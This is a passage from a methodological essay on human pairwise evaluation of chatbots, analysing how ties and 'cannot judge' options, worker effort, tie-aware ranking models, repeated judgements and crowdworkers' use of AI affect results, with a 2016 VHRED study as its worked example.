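Serban and colleagues intended the C key for workers who had no preference and for those who couldn't understand the conversation. But the screen told workers to press C "for continuing if neither is more appropriate", which covers only the first group. Unless the opening instructions explained the other use, a worker who couldn't follow the conversation may have thought they still had to pick A or B.

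A worker may also have no preference because both responses are good or because both are bad. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, for example, both chatbots might correctly say Canberra, or both might wrongly say Sydney. Both results are ties, but a developer would want to know which kind occurred.

Recent arenas like Chatbot Arena often record ties and "both are bad" votes separately. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes in its data were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". *RSI Arena* (2026) ran for four days online and at a conference in San Francisco, and 1,291 votes passed its quality checks. Of these, 159 (12.3%) were ties and 129 (10.0%) were "both are bad". A single tie button would have hidden the fact that nearly half of the votes for neither model called both responses bad.

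The number of "both are bad" votes also depends on what people expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in these votes. It accounts for measured changes in the prompts, models and interface, then attributes any remaining increase to the judges. A higher rate than last year's doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots have become worse.

Neither arena has a button for people who can't judge. Visitors write their own questions, so they rarely have trouble understanding the conversation. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may still be unable to judge the responses.

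Researchers sometimes offer several answers but let one of them cover both a judgment and an inability to judge. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked annotators whether a tweet sounded like natural African American English, and one of the three answers was "Unnatural or too noisy to tell". An annotator who thought the tweet was fake and one who couldn't make sense of it would have given the same answer.

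### How many ties could come from not understanding

We can't separate the reasons for the ties in the 2016 study, but we can limit how many came from workers not understanding the conversation. If workers fail to understand the same share of conversations at a given context length, whichever chatbots they are comparing, and press C on all of them, every comparison at that length will include that share of ties. That share therefore can't exceed the lowest tie rate, and any ties above that rate must have another cause. The lowest rates were 25.2% for short contexts and 21.3% for long ones, both against the LSTM baseline.

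| VHRED against | Short: ties | Short: ties with another cause | Long: ties | Long: ties with another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 25.2% | 0 or more points | 21.3% | 0 or more points |
| HRED | 26.2% | At least 1.0 | 29.1% | At least 7.8 |
| TF-IDF | 30.4% | At least 5.2 | 40.3% | At least 19.0 |

At least 19 percentage points of the ties against TF-IDF on long contexts, nearly half of them, therefore came from something else. The published margins of error would put this figure between about 15 and 23 points at the 90% level. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only seven or eight workers. If one of them had pressed C on everything except the attention checks, the tie rate among the others would have been only about 31%.

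The limit also assumes that misunderstanding doesn't vary with the chatbots, which is only roughly true. The TF-IDF baseline reused replies from a collection, so its replies could introduce slang and topics that a worker might not understand, even if they understood the conversation. When one reply is as bad as "something!!!!!!", workers can choose the other without understanding the conversation, so they may not press C every time they are lost.

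Misunderstanding alone does not explain the pattern of ties well. The tie rate fell by about 4 points from short to long contexts against the LSTM baseline, but rose by about 10 against TF-IDF. If longer conversations were simply easier or harder to understand, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

Many of the extra ties against TF-IDF were probably between two bad replies. TF-IDF won only 11.7% of long-context judgements, so workers can't often have thought its replies were good. When VHRED only tied with TF-IDF, its own reply was probably poor too.

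Chatbots tend to tie more often when they are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among the closely matched pairs. The 2016 study found the opposite, with the fewest ties in its closest comparison (VHRED against the LSTM on long contexts) and the most in its most one-sided. It made only six comparisons, but this result is hard to explain if ties mostly meant that the chatbots were equally good.

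The conversation can also make a tie more likely. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of a question predicted ties on arena websites better than the closeness of the two models' ratings did. A high tie rate may therefore reflect the questions as much as the chatbots.

### Whether people decline to avoid effort

The main objection to a third option is that workers may use it to avoid thinking. Survey researchers have had the same argument about "don't know" answers, and they call settling for a good-enough answer "satisficing". *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The people most attracted to a no-opinion option included those with the least education and those who answered in secret.

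The education finding fits either view, because people with less education may find a question harder or may know less about the subject. The finding about secret answers is more worrying for chatbot studies, because it suggests that people make less effort when nobody is watching, as is the case when an online worker presses C. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) summarizes this work and reports that the option also reduced the number of usable answers without making them better.

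In another test, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans recruited through Prolific whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, but only half saw a "don't know" option. That half gave no opinion 15% of the time, while the other half skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions, or 0.05%. Letting people leave a question blank is therefore almost useless, and a researcher who wants workers to decline when they can't choose should give them a "don't know" button.

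The "don't know" rate ranged from about 6% on the most familiar issues to 38.5% on the estate tax. Low-information respondents, who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly, chose "don't know" about twice as often as the best-informed. Without that option, low-information respondents were split almost evenly on the estate tax, but with it, only 39% wanted to keep the tax. We would expect this difference if many of them had been guessing when they couldn't answer "don't know".

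However, the evidence for guessing was weaker overall. Across all eight issues and all respondents, adding "don't know" moved the balance of opinion an average of only 1 percentage point away from 50–50, which was not statistically significant. On three issues, low-information respondents did not move in the predicted direction. Well-informed people also chose "don't know" about 10% of the time, with little effect on the balance of opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien concluded that the option lets people without an opinion say so, but also gives others an excuse not to work one out.

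Judging strangers' tweets seems more like answering a question about the estate tax than one about abortion. Workers will often lack the necessary background, which is a reason to let them decline to choose. For everyday requests, such as a recipe or a thank-you note, more of the workers who decline would probably have had a preference if they had thought about it.

The objection also applies only to workers who would read more carefully without the third option. Workers who were never going to read would press A or B instead of C. That dilutes the average gap just as much but adds more random variation, so with these workers, offering the third option is slightly better.

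### Discouraging workers from declining too often

Attention checks that count C as wrong will catch workers who always decline to choose. But workers could still pass by choosing A or B when one reply is obviously absurd and C whenever they would have to think.

Declining to choose saves workers less effort if they must write a reason. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked Prolific workers to explain every judgement, including ties, allowing seven minutes and paying $1.75 per example. At that rate, a session of 76 comparisons would take up to nine hours and cost $133, so this requirement suits much shorter sessions. Asking for a reason only after a tie would be cheaper, but it would encourage honest workers to guess to avoid writing.

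A limit on how often a worker may decline is easy to apply but hard to set. Suppose workers may decline at most half of 76 comparisons. A careful worker with a 30% chance of declining each time would almost never exceed that limit. With a 40% chance, similar to the tie rate against TF-IDF on long contexts, about 3% of careful workers would exceed it by chance, and more would if some sessions had harder conversations. Workers who reached the limit would also have to guess on all later comparisons.

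A high rate of C answers works better as a reason to look more closely. If one worker repeatedly pressed C on examples where all the other workers chose the same reply, that worker probably wasn't trying. If the others often pressed C as well, the conversations were probably the problem.

To estimate how much the option reduces workers' effort, a researcher could randomly withhold it from half of them and look at the comparisons that many of the other half declined to judge. If the workers without the option mostly choose the same reply in such a comparison, some of those who declined could probably have judged it too. If the workers without the option split evenly, they were probably guessing or the replies were equally good.

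### Separating the reasons

The most direct improvement on the 2016 design is to offer five answers: A, B, both good, both bad, and cannot judge. This would also make it easier to catch workers who click at random, because they would pass each check one time in five and avoid exclusion under the 2016 rule only 2.7% of the time, compared with 11% with three answers. The disadvantage is that workers would have more to read and remember on every screen.

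Another possibility is to keep three keys and ask workers who press C whether the replies were equally good, equally bad, or impossible to judge. With tie rates of 20% to 40%, this would add about 15 to 30 keypresses to a session. It would also make pressing C slightly slower than choosing a reply, which might discourage lazy workers from using it without deterring many honest ones.

Researchers can also learn whether tied replies were good by asking workers to score them. For *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 before choosing between them or declaring a tie. These scores distinguish a tie between two replies scored 5 from a tie between two scored 1. But annotators must make three judgements per pair instead of one, and the scores still don't identify annotators who couldn't judge.

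The software used by Sedoc and colleagues recorded a tie without asking a worker when two chatbots gave exactly the same reply. This saves money and leaves fewer ties whose cause is unknown.

Workers could also swap a conversation they can't judge for another. Malaviya and colleagues let people skip a question if they were unfamiliar with its topic, and still collected three judgements for every example. Skipping keeps people from choosing a tie because they didn't understand the conversation, and leaves each conversation to people who think they know something about it. However, overconfident people won't skip, and lazy ones may skip until they get a short question. Researchers should record every skip and report how often people skipped, which Malaviya and colleagues did not do. These records would also help identify unsuitable conversations, since one that eight of eleven people skipped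 probably doesn't belong in the study.

The same experiment shows that ties don't always mean that workers lack information. Some workers saw only a question and two answers, while others also saw details of what the user wanted, such as their budget for a trip. For one pair of models, the majority verdict on the same answers was a tie in 3.75% of examples without these details and 17.65% with them. These percentages come from fewer than 100 examples each, and ties became slightly rarer for another pair. But some workers who chose confidently without the details may have been judging on style, and might have called a tie if they had known what the user needed.

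Matching workers to conversations deals with the problem earlier. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators from the same group as a post's author recognised the author's emotions better than outsiders did, though the difference looked small. For tweets in African American English, a researcher could ask workers beforehand about their experience with the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this, asking annotators whether they identified as speakers, which region's variety they knew best, and how familiar they were with the dialect in writing and on social media.

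Community Alignment matched people by language, and 66% of its comparisons were not in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also had annotators write every message after the first, so that they would at least know what they had meant. This is harder with existing conversations, particularly if the topics vary as much as they do on Twitter.

Matching workers to messages by language can also fail when a single message mixes languages. *AfriSenti* (2023), a collection of tweets in African languages, included Mozambican tweets that mixed several of the country's languages. Some annotators didn't know all of them and had trouble working out what the writer meant. Even well-matched workers need a way to say that they can't judge.

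## How to count the judgements that favour neither reply

On long contexts, excluding ties gives VHRED a score of 80.4% against the TF-IDF baseline, but counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot gives only 68.1%. Against the LSTM baseline, where workers chose neither reply about half as often, the two methods give 53.2% and 52.6%.

Serban and colleagues reported wins, losses and ties separately, which is the safest way to report a single comparison because readers can then count the ties however they like. Anyone who wants one score per chatbot has to decide how much a tie counts. The table below gives VHRED's score, in per cent, under four ways of counting the published results.

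| VHRED against | Contexts | Ties dropped | Ties split | All ties to the opponent | All ties to VHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Short | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.3 | 57.5 |
| HRED | Short | 56.8 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 68.2 |
| TF-IDF | Short | 74.2 | 66.8 | 51.6 | 82.0 |
| LSTM | Long | 53.2 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 63.2 |
| HRED | Long | 58.5 | 56.1 | 41.5 | 70.6 |
| TF-IDF | Long | 80.4 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 88.2 |

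### Dropping or splitting ties

A researcher can drop the ties by dividing wins by the total of wins and losses. Against the LSTM on long contexts, this gives 41.9/(41.9 + 36.8) = 53.2%. This method works when ties come from workers who couldn't follow the conversation, since those ties contain no information about either chatbot. It is misleading when workers can't see a difference. A chatbot with 8 wins, 2 losses and 990 ties would score 80%, even though workers saw no difference in 99% of the comparisons.

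To split the ties, the researcher adds half of them to the wins: 41.9 + 21.3/2 = 52.6%. This is the score we would expect if undecided workers tossed a coin when they had to choose. Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) made the same assumption when they simulated forced choice in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*. Splitting misleads when something other than the chatbots causes the ties. If a researcher added a hundred conversations in slang that no worker understood, the better chatbot's score would move towards 50%, much as it does when workers click at random.

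*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists a third method, which gives both sides a full win for every tie. VHRED would then score 62.9% against TF-IDF on long contexts. This is even closer to 50% because each tie adds two wins to the total, while any other judgement adds one.

Dropping ties and splitting them equally always put the same chatbot ahead when two are compared directly, but the two methods can rank several chatbots differently. Suppose two new chatbots each face the same opponent. One gets 40% wins, 20% losses and 40% ties, and the other gets 62% wins, 35% losses and 3% ties. The first scores higher if ties are dropped (66.7% to 63.9%), but the second scores higher if ties are split (63.5% to 60%).

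How we count ties also affects whether VHRED seems to handle long conversations better than short ones, which is what Serban and colleagues wanted to learn by testing two lengths. From short to long contexts, its score against TF-IDF rises by about 6 points if we drop the ties and by about 1 point if we split them, while its share of outright wins falls by almost 4 points. I would not read much into any of these changes.

 

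Dropping ties shrinks the sample but loses almost no evidence. If we treat the judgements as independent, VHRED's long-context score against the LSTM is 53.2 ± 2.6 with ties dropped and 52.6 ± 2.0 with ties split, at the 90% level. Splitting ties narrows the interval but moves the score closer to 50% by about the same proportion, so the evidence that VHRED is ahead is about equally strong.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* makes the difference look larger. For a fairly close pair of models on Chatbot Arena, the winner's margin above 50% was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties split. Detecting the margin took 186 judgements with ties dropped and 300 with ties split, but the 186 include only judgements with a winner. If both margins describe the same pair, about 21% of judgements were ties, so a researcher would have to collect about 235 to get those 186. The 300 seems to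 come from a formula for judgements that are all wins or losses, which overstates the variation when some count as a half. With the right formula, splitting ties also takes about 235 judgements.

### What a forced choice could have shown

Splitting the undecided judgements between the two replies means guessing what those workers would have chosen without the C key. We can avoid guessing by calculating VHRED's worst and best cases. VHRED would have won 41.9% of the long-context judgements if every undecided worker had chosen the LSTM's reply, and 63.2% if they had all chosen VHRED's. Against TF-IDF, the range is 47.9% to 88.2%. These bounds assume only that workers who did choose a reply would have made the same choice without the third option.

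By this standard, the study shows very little. Only the short-context comparison with TF-IDF has a lower bound above 50%, at 51.6%, but its margin of error of 3.3 points extends below 50%. The distance between the bounds is the tie rate, so recruiting more workers would not narrow it.

The bounds are wide because they allow for some very unlikely behaviour. VHRED's score against TF-IDF would be as low as 47.9% only if every undecided worker chose TF-IDF, although workers with a preference chose VHRED four times out of five. A more informative calculation is how the undecided workers would have to split to change the winner. If a share q of them chose VHRED, its score would be wins + q × ties. On long contexts, that score is 50% when q is 5% against TF-IDF, 29% against HRED and 38% against the LSTM.

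The win over TF-IDF is therefore safe for practical purposes, despite the worst-case bound, but the win over the LSTM is not. Workers preferred the LSTM's blander replies on short contexts, so undecided workers might well have favoured them by 62 to 38.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. If undecided workers would have split no more unevenly than 60 to 40 in either direction, VHRED's long-context score would be between 50.4% and 54.7% against the LSTM, and between 64.0% and 72.1% against TF-IDF. If they would have leaned the same way as the other workers, but no more strongly, the score would be between the one obtained by splitting the undecided judgements evenly and the one obtained by dropping them. This second assumption is plausible for workers with a faint preference, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for workers who couldn't understand the conversation.

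A researcher could estimate q instead of assuming it, by withholding the third option from a random half of the workers. Suppose VHRED wins 55% of those workers' judgements, while the other half give it 41.9% wins and 21.3% ties. Then q is (55 − 41.9)/21.3, or about 62%.

### Giving each chatbot a strength

With more than two chatbots, researchers usually fit a model that gives each one a strength. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If chatbots i and j have strengths πᵢ and πⱼ, then

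P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

A chatbot three times as strong as its opponent should win three comparisons out of four. For a single pair, the best estimate of the strength ratio is wins divided by losses. By this estimate, VHRED is 1.14 times as strong as the LSTM and 4.09 times as strong as TF-IDF on long contexts. Leaderboards often convert such ratios to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, VHRED would lead the LSTM by about 23 points and TF-IDF by about 245.

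The model can also predict the result for two chatbots that nobody has compared directly. Here the LSTM would be 4.09/1.14 = 3.6 times as strong as TF-IDF and should beat it 78% of the time. The 2016 study can't test this prediction because every comparison included VHRED.

Such predictions can fail for similar chatbots. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that giving each model one score produced the wrong odds for related models on Chatbot Arena, although correcting for this barely changed the ranking. VHRED and HRED are closely related, so a strength ratio estimated from their direct comparison may not predict their results against other chatbots well.

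The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties, so researchers have to drop them or split them between the two chatbots first. Splitting is still common. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) splits ties for its Bradley–Terry ranking, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does the same with Chatbot Arena votes after removing those for "both bad".

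### Adding a tie parameter

Davidson's 1970 extension of the model includes ties through an extra parameter, ν:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

If ν is 0, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If two chatbots are equally strong, a tie is ν times as likely as a win for a given chatbot. For a fixed ν, ties become rarer as the gap in strength between the chatbots grows.

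*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) splits Davidson's model into two parts, one for whether there is a tie and one for which side wins if there isn't. The second part is ordinary Bradley–Terry, so for a single pair the strength ratio is still wins divided by losses. The tie parameter is ties/√(wins × losses). We can therefore fit the long-context results by hand.

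| VHRED against | Strength ratio | Tie parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 41.9/36.8 = 1.14 | 21.3/√(41.9 × 36.8) = 0.54 |
| TF-IDF | 47.9/11.7 = 4.09 | 40.3/√(47.9 × 11.7) = 1.70 |

Davidson's model normally uses one tie parameter for all pairs, but the values for these two pairs are far apart. With the LSTM's value of 0.54, the model predicts ties in 17.7% of the comparisons with TF-IDF, whereas the actual rate was 40.3%. It predicts fewer ties against TF-IDF because the two chatbots are very unequal, but workers chose neither reply more often in those comparisons.

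Fitting both rows with one shared tie parameter gives a compromise value of about 0.78. The model then predicts tie rates of 28% against the LSTM and 25% against TF-IDF, both badly wrong. Sharing the parameter also makes the fitted strengths depend on wins plus half the ties, which lowers VHRED's strength ratio over TF-IDF from 4.09 to about 2.9. A researcher who chose Davidson's model to avoid splitting ties would therefore still get much of the effect of splitting them.

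Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with much more data. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, they fitted statistical models to about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons among 129 chatbots. With one tie parameter for all chatbots, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Giving each chatbot its own tie parameters, and adding the contributions of the two chatbots in each pair, reduced the errors about a hundredfold. The top of the ranking was stable across the statistical models, while lower-ranked chatbots moved more. Better tie modelling therefore seems to matter more for predicting votes than for finding the best chatbot.

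Davidson's model has also done poorly outside chatbot research. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* found that it fitted significantly worse than adding, splitting or dropping ties. Glickman (2025) notes in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* that people rarely use standard tie models because these fit real data poorly. His own model, developed for chess, allows ties to be more common between stronger players. In the 2016 results, ties were most common against the weakest chatbot, which suggests the reverse pattern for early chatbots.

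Rao and Kupper had proposed a different model in 1967. They assumed that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between two options is below a threshold. The formula for a win is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + νπⱼ),

where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means a wider threshold. Ties take up whatever probability remains after wins and losses. Fitting this by hand gives VHRED a strength ratio of 1.11 over the LSTM, with ν = 1.54, and 2.63 over TF-IDF, with ν = 2.87. One shared threshold would fit badly here too.

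Both models reproduce the TF-IDF row exactly when that row has its own tie parameter, yet one makes VHRED 4.1 times as strong and the other 2.6 times. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains the difference. Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of wins to losses to equal the ratio of strengths, and Rao and Kupper's model doesn't satisfy it. Strengths from the two models are therefore on different scales, so they aren't directly comparable.

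### Draws on chatbot leaderboards

Leaderboards that use Elo updates treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good. If one model leads another by 100 points, its expected score is 64%, and with a step size of 32, a draw moves about 4.5 points from the leader to its opponent. This makes sense in chess, but a draw between two correct answers to an easy question is almost no evidence about which model is better.

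In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether draws improve ratings. They used about 160,000 votes from three arena datasets, where 30–40% of votes were draws. For each vote, they predicted the result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved the predictions by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

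These improvements are relative, and the absolute gains are small. With Bradley–Terry ratings, for example, accuracy on votes about search tools rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Still, if draws were good evidence of equal skill, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the questions in 3,000 of the votes. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on the rest, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings had little effect on draws, which were only 4–11% less likely even in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps.

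*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* seems to contradict this. It found that closely matched models tie more often, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and the winner's margin. Both results could be right. Averaging hundreds of votes for each pair removes most of the variation between questions, which makes the difference between the models easier to see. For a single vote, the question may matter much more.

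The two analyses may also have counted different things. A draw rate of 30–40% is about what we would expect from adding "tie" and "both are bad" votes, but the median tie rate in the second analysis was only 11.4%. Combining the two kinds of vote could hide a relationship, because easy questions should produce more pairs of good answers and hard questions more pairs of bad ones.

Another reason to keep "both are bad" votes separate is that their share can rise while the share of ties stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* followed pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena from January to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by about 14 percentage points, but the share of ties did not change, and the stronger model kept winning about 66.5% of the votes that had a winner.

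Dropping the "both are bad" votes would correctly show that preferences between the two models had not changed. If a leaderboard split those votes between the models instead, the stronger model's score would fall by about 2.3 points (14% of 16.5). A researcher comparing scores from different years could mistake this for the weaker model catching up.

### Estimating how reliable each voter is

Some models estimate the quality of the questions or the voters together with the strength of the chatbots. In *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Sedoc and Ungar (2020) adapted a method from educational testing to estimate how useful each question is for telling two chatbots apart. They gave each question a net score, counting +1 for every vote for one chatbot, −1 for every vote for the other and 0 for a tie.

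A net score can hide disagreement. When two chatbots answered "what is immoral?", one worker preferred the second chatbot and two declared a tie, for a net score of +1. When the prompt was "spiderman", two workers preferred the second chatbot and one preferred the first, which also gives a net score of +1. The workers were mostly indifferent in the first case but divided in the second.

Sedoc and Ungar did not model individual workers because this would have required many judgements from each. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, did so with votes from the early months of Chatbot Arena. Their model gives each voter k an ability θₖ:

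P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−θₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the models' ratings. A voter with high ability nearly always prefers the higher-rated model. A voter with an ability of 0 is equally likely to prefer either, and one with negative ability tends to prefer the lower-rated one. The method estimates ratings and abilities together, on the assumption that most voters are responsible. Without that assumption, it could turn the whole ranking upside down and fit the votes equally well.

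When Liu, Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted some voters' choices, for example by reversing them, the model identified those voters with about 90% accuracy. On real votes, including voter abilities in the model improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had to discard anyone with fewer than 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of the original 33,000 votes.

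The model counts a tie as half a win, which can make cautious voters look incompetent. Someone who always chose a tie would get an ability of 0, the same as someone who voted at random. Like other measures of agreement, the model can also penalise a careful person with unusual taste. It is therefore better for finding voters to investigate than for discarding them automatically.

### Judgements from the same worker

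Even if every worker is reliable, 78 judgements from one person provide less information than 78 from different people. Someone who likes short replies will tend to favour the same chatbot throughout. *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a 2012 review, notes that the standard models assume independent observations and that allowing for dependence is more realistic.

The 2016 intervals do not account for workers who gave more than one judgement. Their widths match what about 5,200 independent judgements would give, close to the 5,363 that Serban and colleagues collected. Correcting for repeated workers would have made the intervals wider.

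Allowing for rounding, the total is roughly 5,115 to 5,280, which is 80 to 250 below 5,363, or about one to three sessions. The 5,363 figure may include workers whom the researchers later excluded. If so, the attention checks removed very few people, but this is only a guess.

Having each worker make many judgements could increase the standard error of the average. If each worker makes m judgements and any two by the same worker have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent judgements. With 78 judgements per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be 1 + 77 × 0.05 = 4.85 times as large, and the standard error, which is its square root, would be about 2.2 times as large.

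The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, because we can't estimate the actual value from the published results. A correlation of this size is not extreme. With VHRED winning 41.9% of judgements overall, it would mean that about two thirds of workers preferred VHRED between 31% and 53% of the time. The table shows how this would affect VHRED's lead (its wins minus its losses, in percentage points).

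| VHRED against | Contexts | Lead | 90% margin if independent | 90% margin if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Short | −10.2 | ±4.5 | ±9.9 |
| HRED | Short | 10.1 | ±4.8 | ±10.6 |
| TF-IDF | Short | 33.7 | ±5.0 | ±11.0 |
| LSTM | Long | 5.1 | ±4.0 | ±8.9 |
| HRED | Long | 12.1 | ±4.8 | ±10.5 |
| TF-IDF | Long | 36.2 | ±4.7 | ±10.3 |

Both wins over TF-IDF would remain clear. The short-context loss to the LSTM and the results against HRED would become borderline. A correlation of just 0.008 would make the 90% interval for the long-context win over the LSTM include zero.

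Judgements can be dependent even when they come from different workers. Three or four people judged each example in 2016, and if one chatbot happened to write an unusually good reply, they would all tend to prefer it. Similar questions cause the same problem. Sedoc and Ungar's 200 questions included both "are you a leader or a follower?" and "are you a follower or a leader?", so they grouped questions with strongly correlated results to avoid overstating significance.

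Votes on large leaderboards can also depend on one another. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the standard error of the main estimate was 0.07 when the researchers allowed for dependence among votes on the same pair of models, and 0.18 when they also allowed for events that affected all votes in the same week. The most active 1% of voters there cast 22% of the votes. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* did not identify voters, so nobody could use it to correct for people who voted many times.

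### Resampling by worker

If a researcher knows who made each judgement, resampling by worker gives a better interval without guessing ρ. For a study with eight workers, a program draws eight names at random, putting each name back each time, so some workers appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the chatbot's lead from all the judgements of each worker drawn, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the results form the interval.

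Suppose a chatbot's leads among eight workers are 20, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5 and −48 points, for an average of 5. The last worker is missing from about 34% of the draws, where the lead averages 12.6 points, and appears at least twice in about 26%. When that worker appears exactly twice, the lead averages −2.6. The interval will therefore extend well below zero, which correctly shows that the result depends on one person. Resampling individual judgements would not reveal this, because every draw would contain roughly the same share of that worker's votes.

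Resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only seven or eight workers, as in the long-context comparison with TF-IDF. A simple alternative is to calculate one lead per worker and use a t-interval, which allows for the small number of workers. With eight workers, its 90% multiplier is 1.895 instead of 1.645. If several workers judged the same examples, the researcher should also resample the examples.

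It is better to avoid the problem by recruiting more workers and giving each of them less to do. The simulation by Thorleiksdóttir and colleagues did not show this advantage because its workers differed only in ability, not in taste. Reaching a confident decision took about 344 judgements when one worker judged everything, compared with 338 when a different worker judged each pair. With real people, a thousand judgements from one worker might show very precisely what that worker likes but little about other people's preferences.

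For the long-context comparison with TF-IDF, 58 workers making ten judgements each would have supplied about as many judgements as the seven or eight sessions did. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be 1.2 times what it would be if the judgements were independent, instead of 2.2 times. But four attention checks would make up more than a quarter of such a short session, so the researcher would probably have to use fewer checks or screen workers beforehand.

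## When workers use AI to answer

In 2016, a worker who passed at least three of the four attention checks had probably read them, because the only other way to pass was to guess. A worker can now give the comparison to a chatbot and copy its answer. If the chatbot picks the sensible reply in 99% of attention checks, the 2016 rule would keep a worker who copied every answer 99.9% of the time. It would keep a careful worker who slips on 5% of checks 98.6% of the time, so it would be slightly more likely to exclude the careful worker.

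Checks that tell people which answer to select have the same weakness. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports a test for Prolific in which people passed them 86% of the time and AI agents (programs that can operate a web browser by themselves) passed 68% of the time. Only an agent that Prolific had built failed at a significant rate. These checks can still catch people who click at random, but passing them is no longer good evidence that a person read the conversation.

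### Asking a chatbot or handing over the task

A worker may ask a chatbot about a few comparisons, or a program may open the study, answer everything and submit it. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call the first "partial mediation" and the second "full delegation", with no clear line between them. The platform can try to keep a program from getting an account, but that doesn't stop a real person who already has an account from asking a chatbot.

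Workers also ask for different kinds of help. Someone judging replies to the tweet that ends "what's poppin in toronto homie" could ask a chatbot what the phrase means and then choose a reply. The preference would still be the worker's own, but better informed. Another worker could ask the chatbot which reply is better and press the key it suggests. The researcher receives only an A or B in either case, which doesn't show which kind of help the worker used.

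Even people who read everything may end up giving the AI's opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 people to label quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model. Those who saw suggestions followed them so often that the majority labels changed significantly. When the researchers scored AI models against these labels, the models looked more accurate than when scored against the labels from unaided workers.

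Schroeder and her colleagues also included questions to test understanding. People failed 11.6% of these overall, and the suggestions made no significant difference. The suggestions didn't make people faster either, so completion times wouldn't have shown who was using them. The researchers supplied the suggestions, so the experiment measured how readily people follow AI advice but not how often they seek it.

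### An AI model's preference counted as a person's

Suppose careful workers prefer one chatbot by G points, an AI model prefers it by H points, and the AI model makes a fraction a of all judgements. The observed gap is then (1 − a)G + aH. If the workers prefer the first chatbot by 15 points and the AI model prefers the second by 40, the first chatbot leads by 14.5 points when the AI model makes 1% of judgements and by 9.5 points when it makes 10%. At 40%, the second chatbot leads by 7 points.

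When workers copy an AI model's answers, the errors may not cancel out as people's own errors often do. Aquilina and colleagues had outsiders judge distress in Reddit posts without knowing which community the posts came from. Compared with the communities' own verdicts, the outsiders overestimated distress in 18% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and all the open-weight models tested tended to overestimate distress when the community saw little or none, though Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. If the outsiders had copied one of the models that overestimated distress, the results would have shifted towards more distress.

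AI use also undermines the option to choose neither reply (C). A worker who would have pressed C on the Dutch conversation from the 2016 study can now ask a chatbot which reply is better and enter A or B instead. The tie rate falls, and the researcher may conclude that workers understood the conversations well.

Asking a chatbot only for a translation is less harmful, but the chatbot might correct VHRED's broken Dutch while translating it. The worker would then judge a better reply than the one VHRED produced.

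### How often workers ask a chatbot

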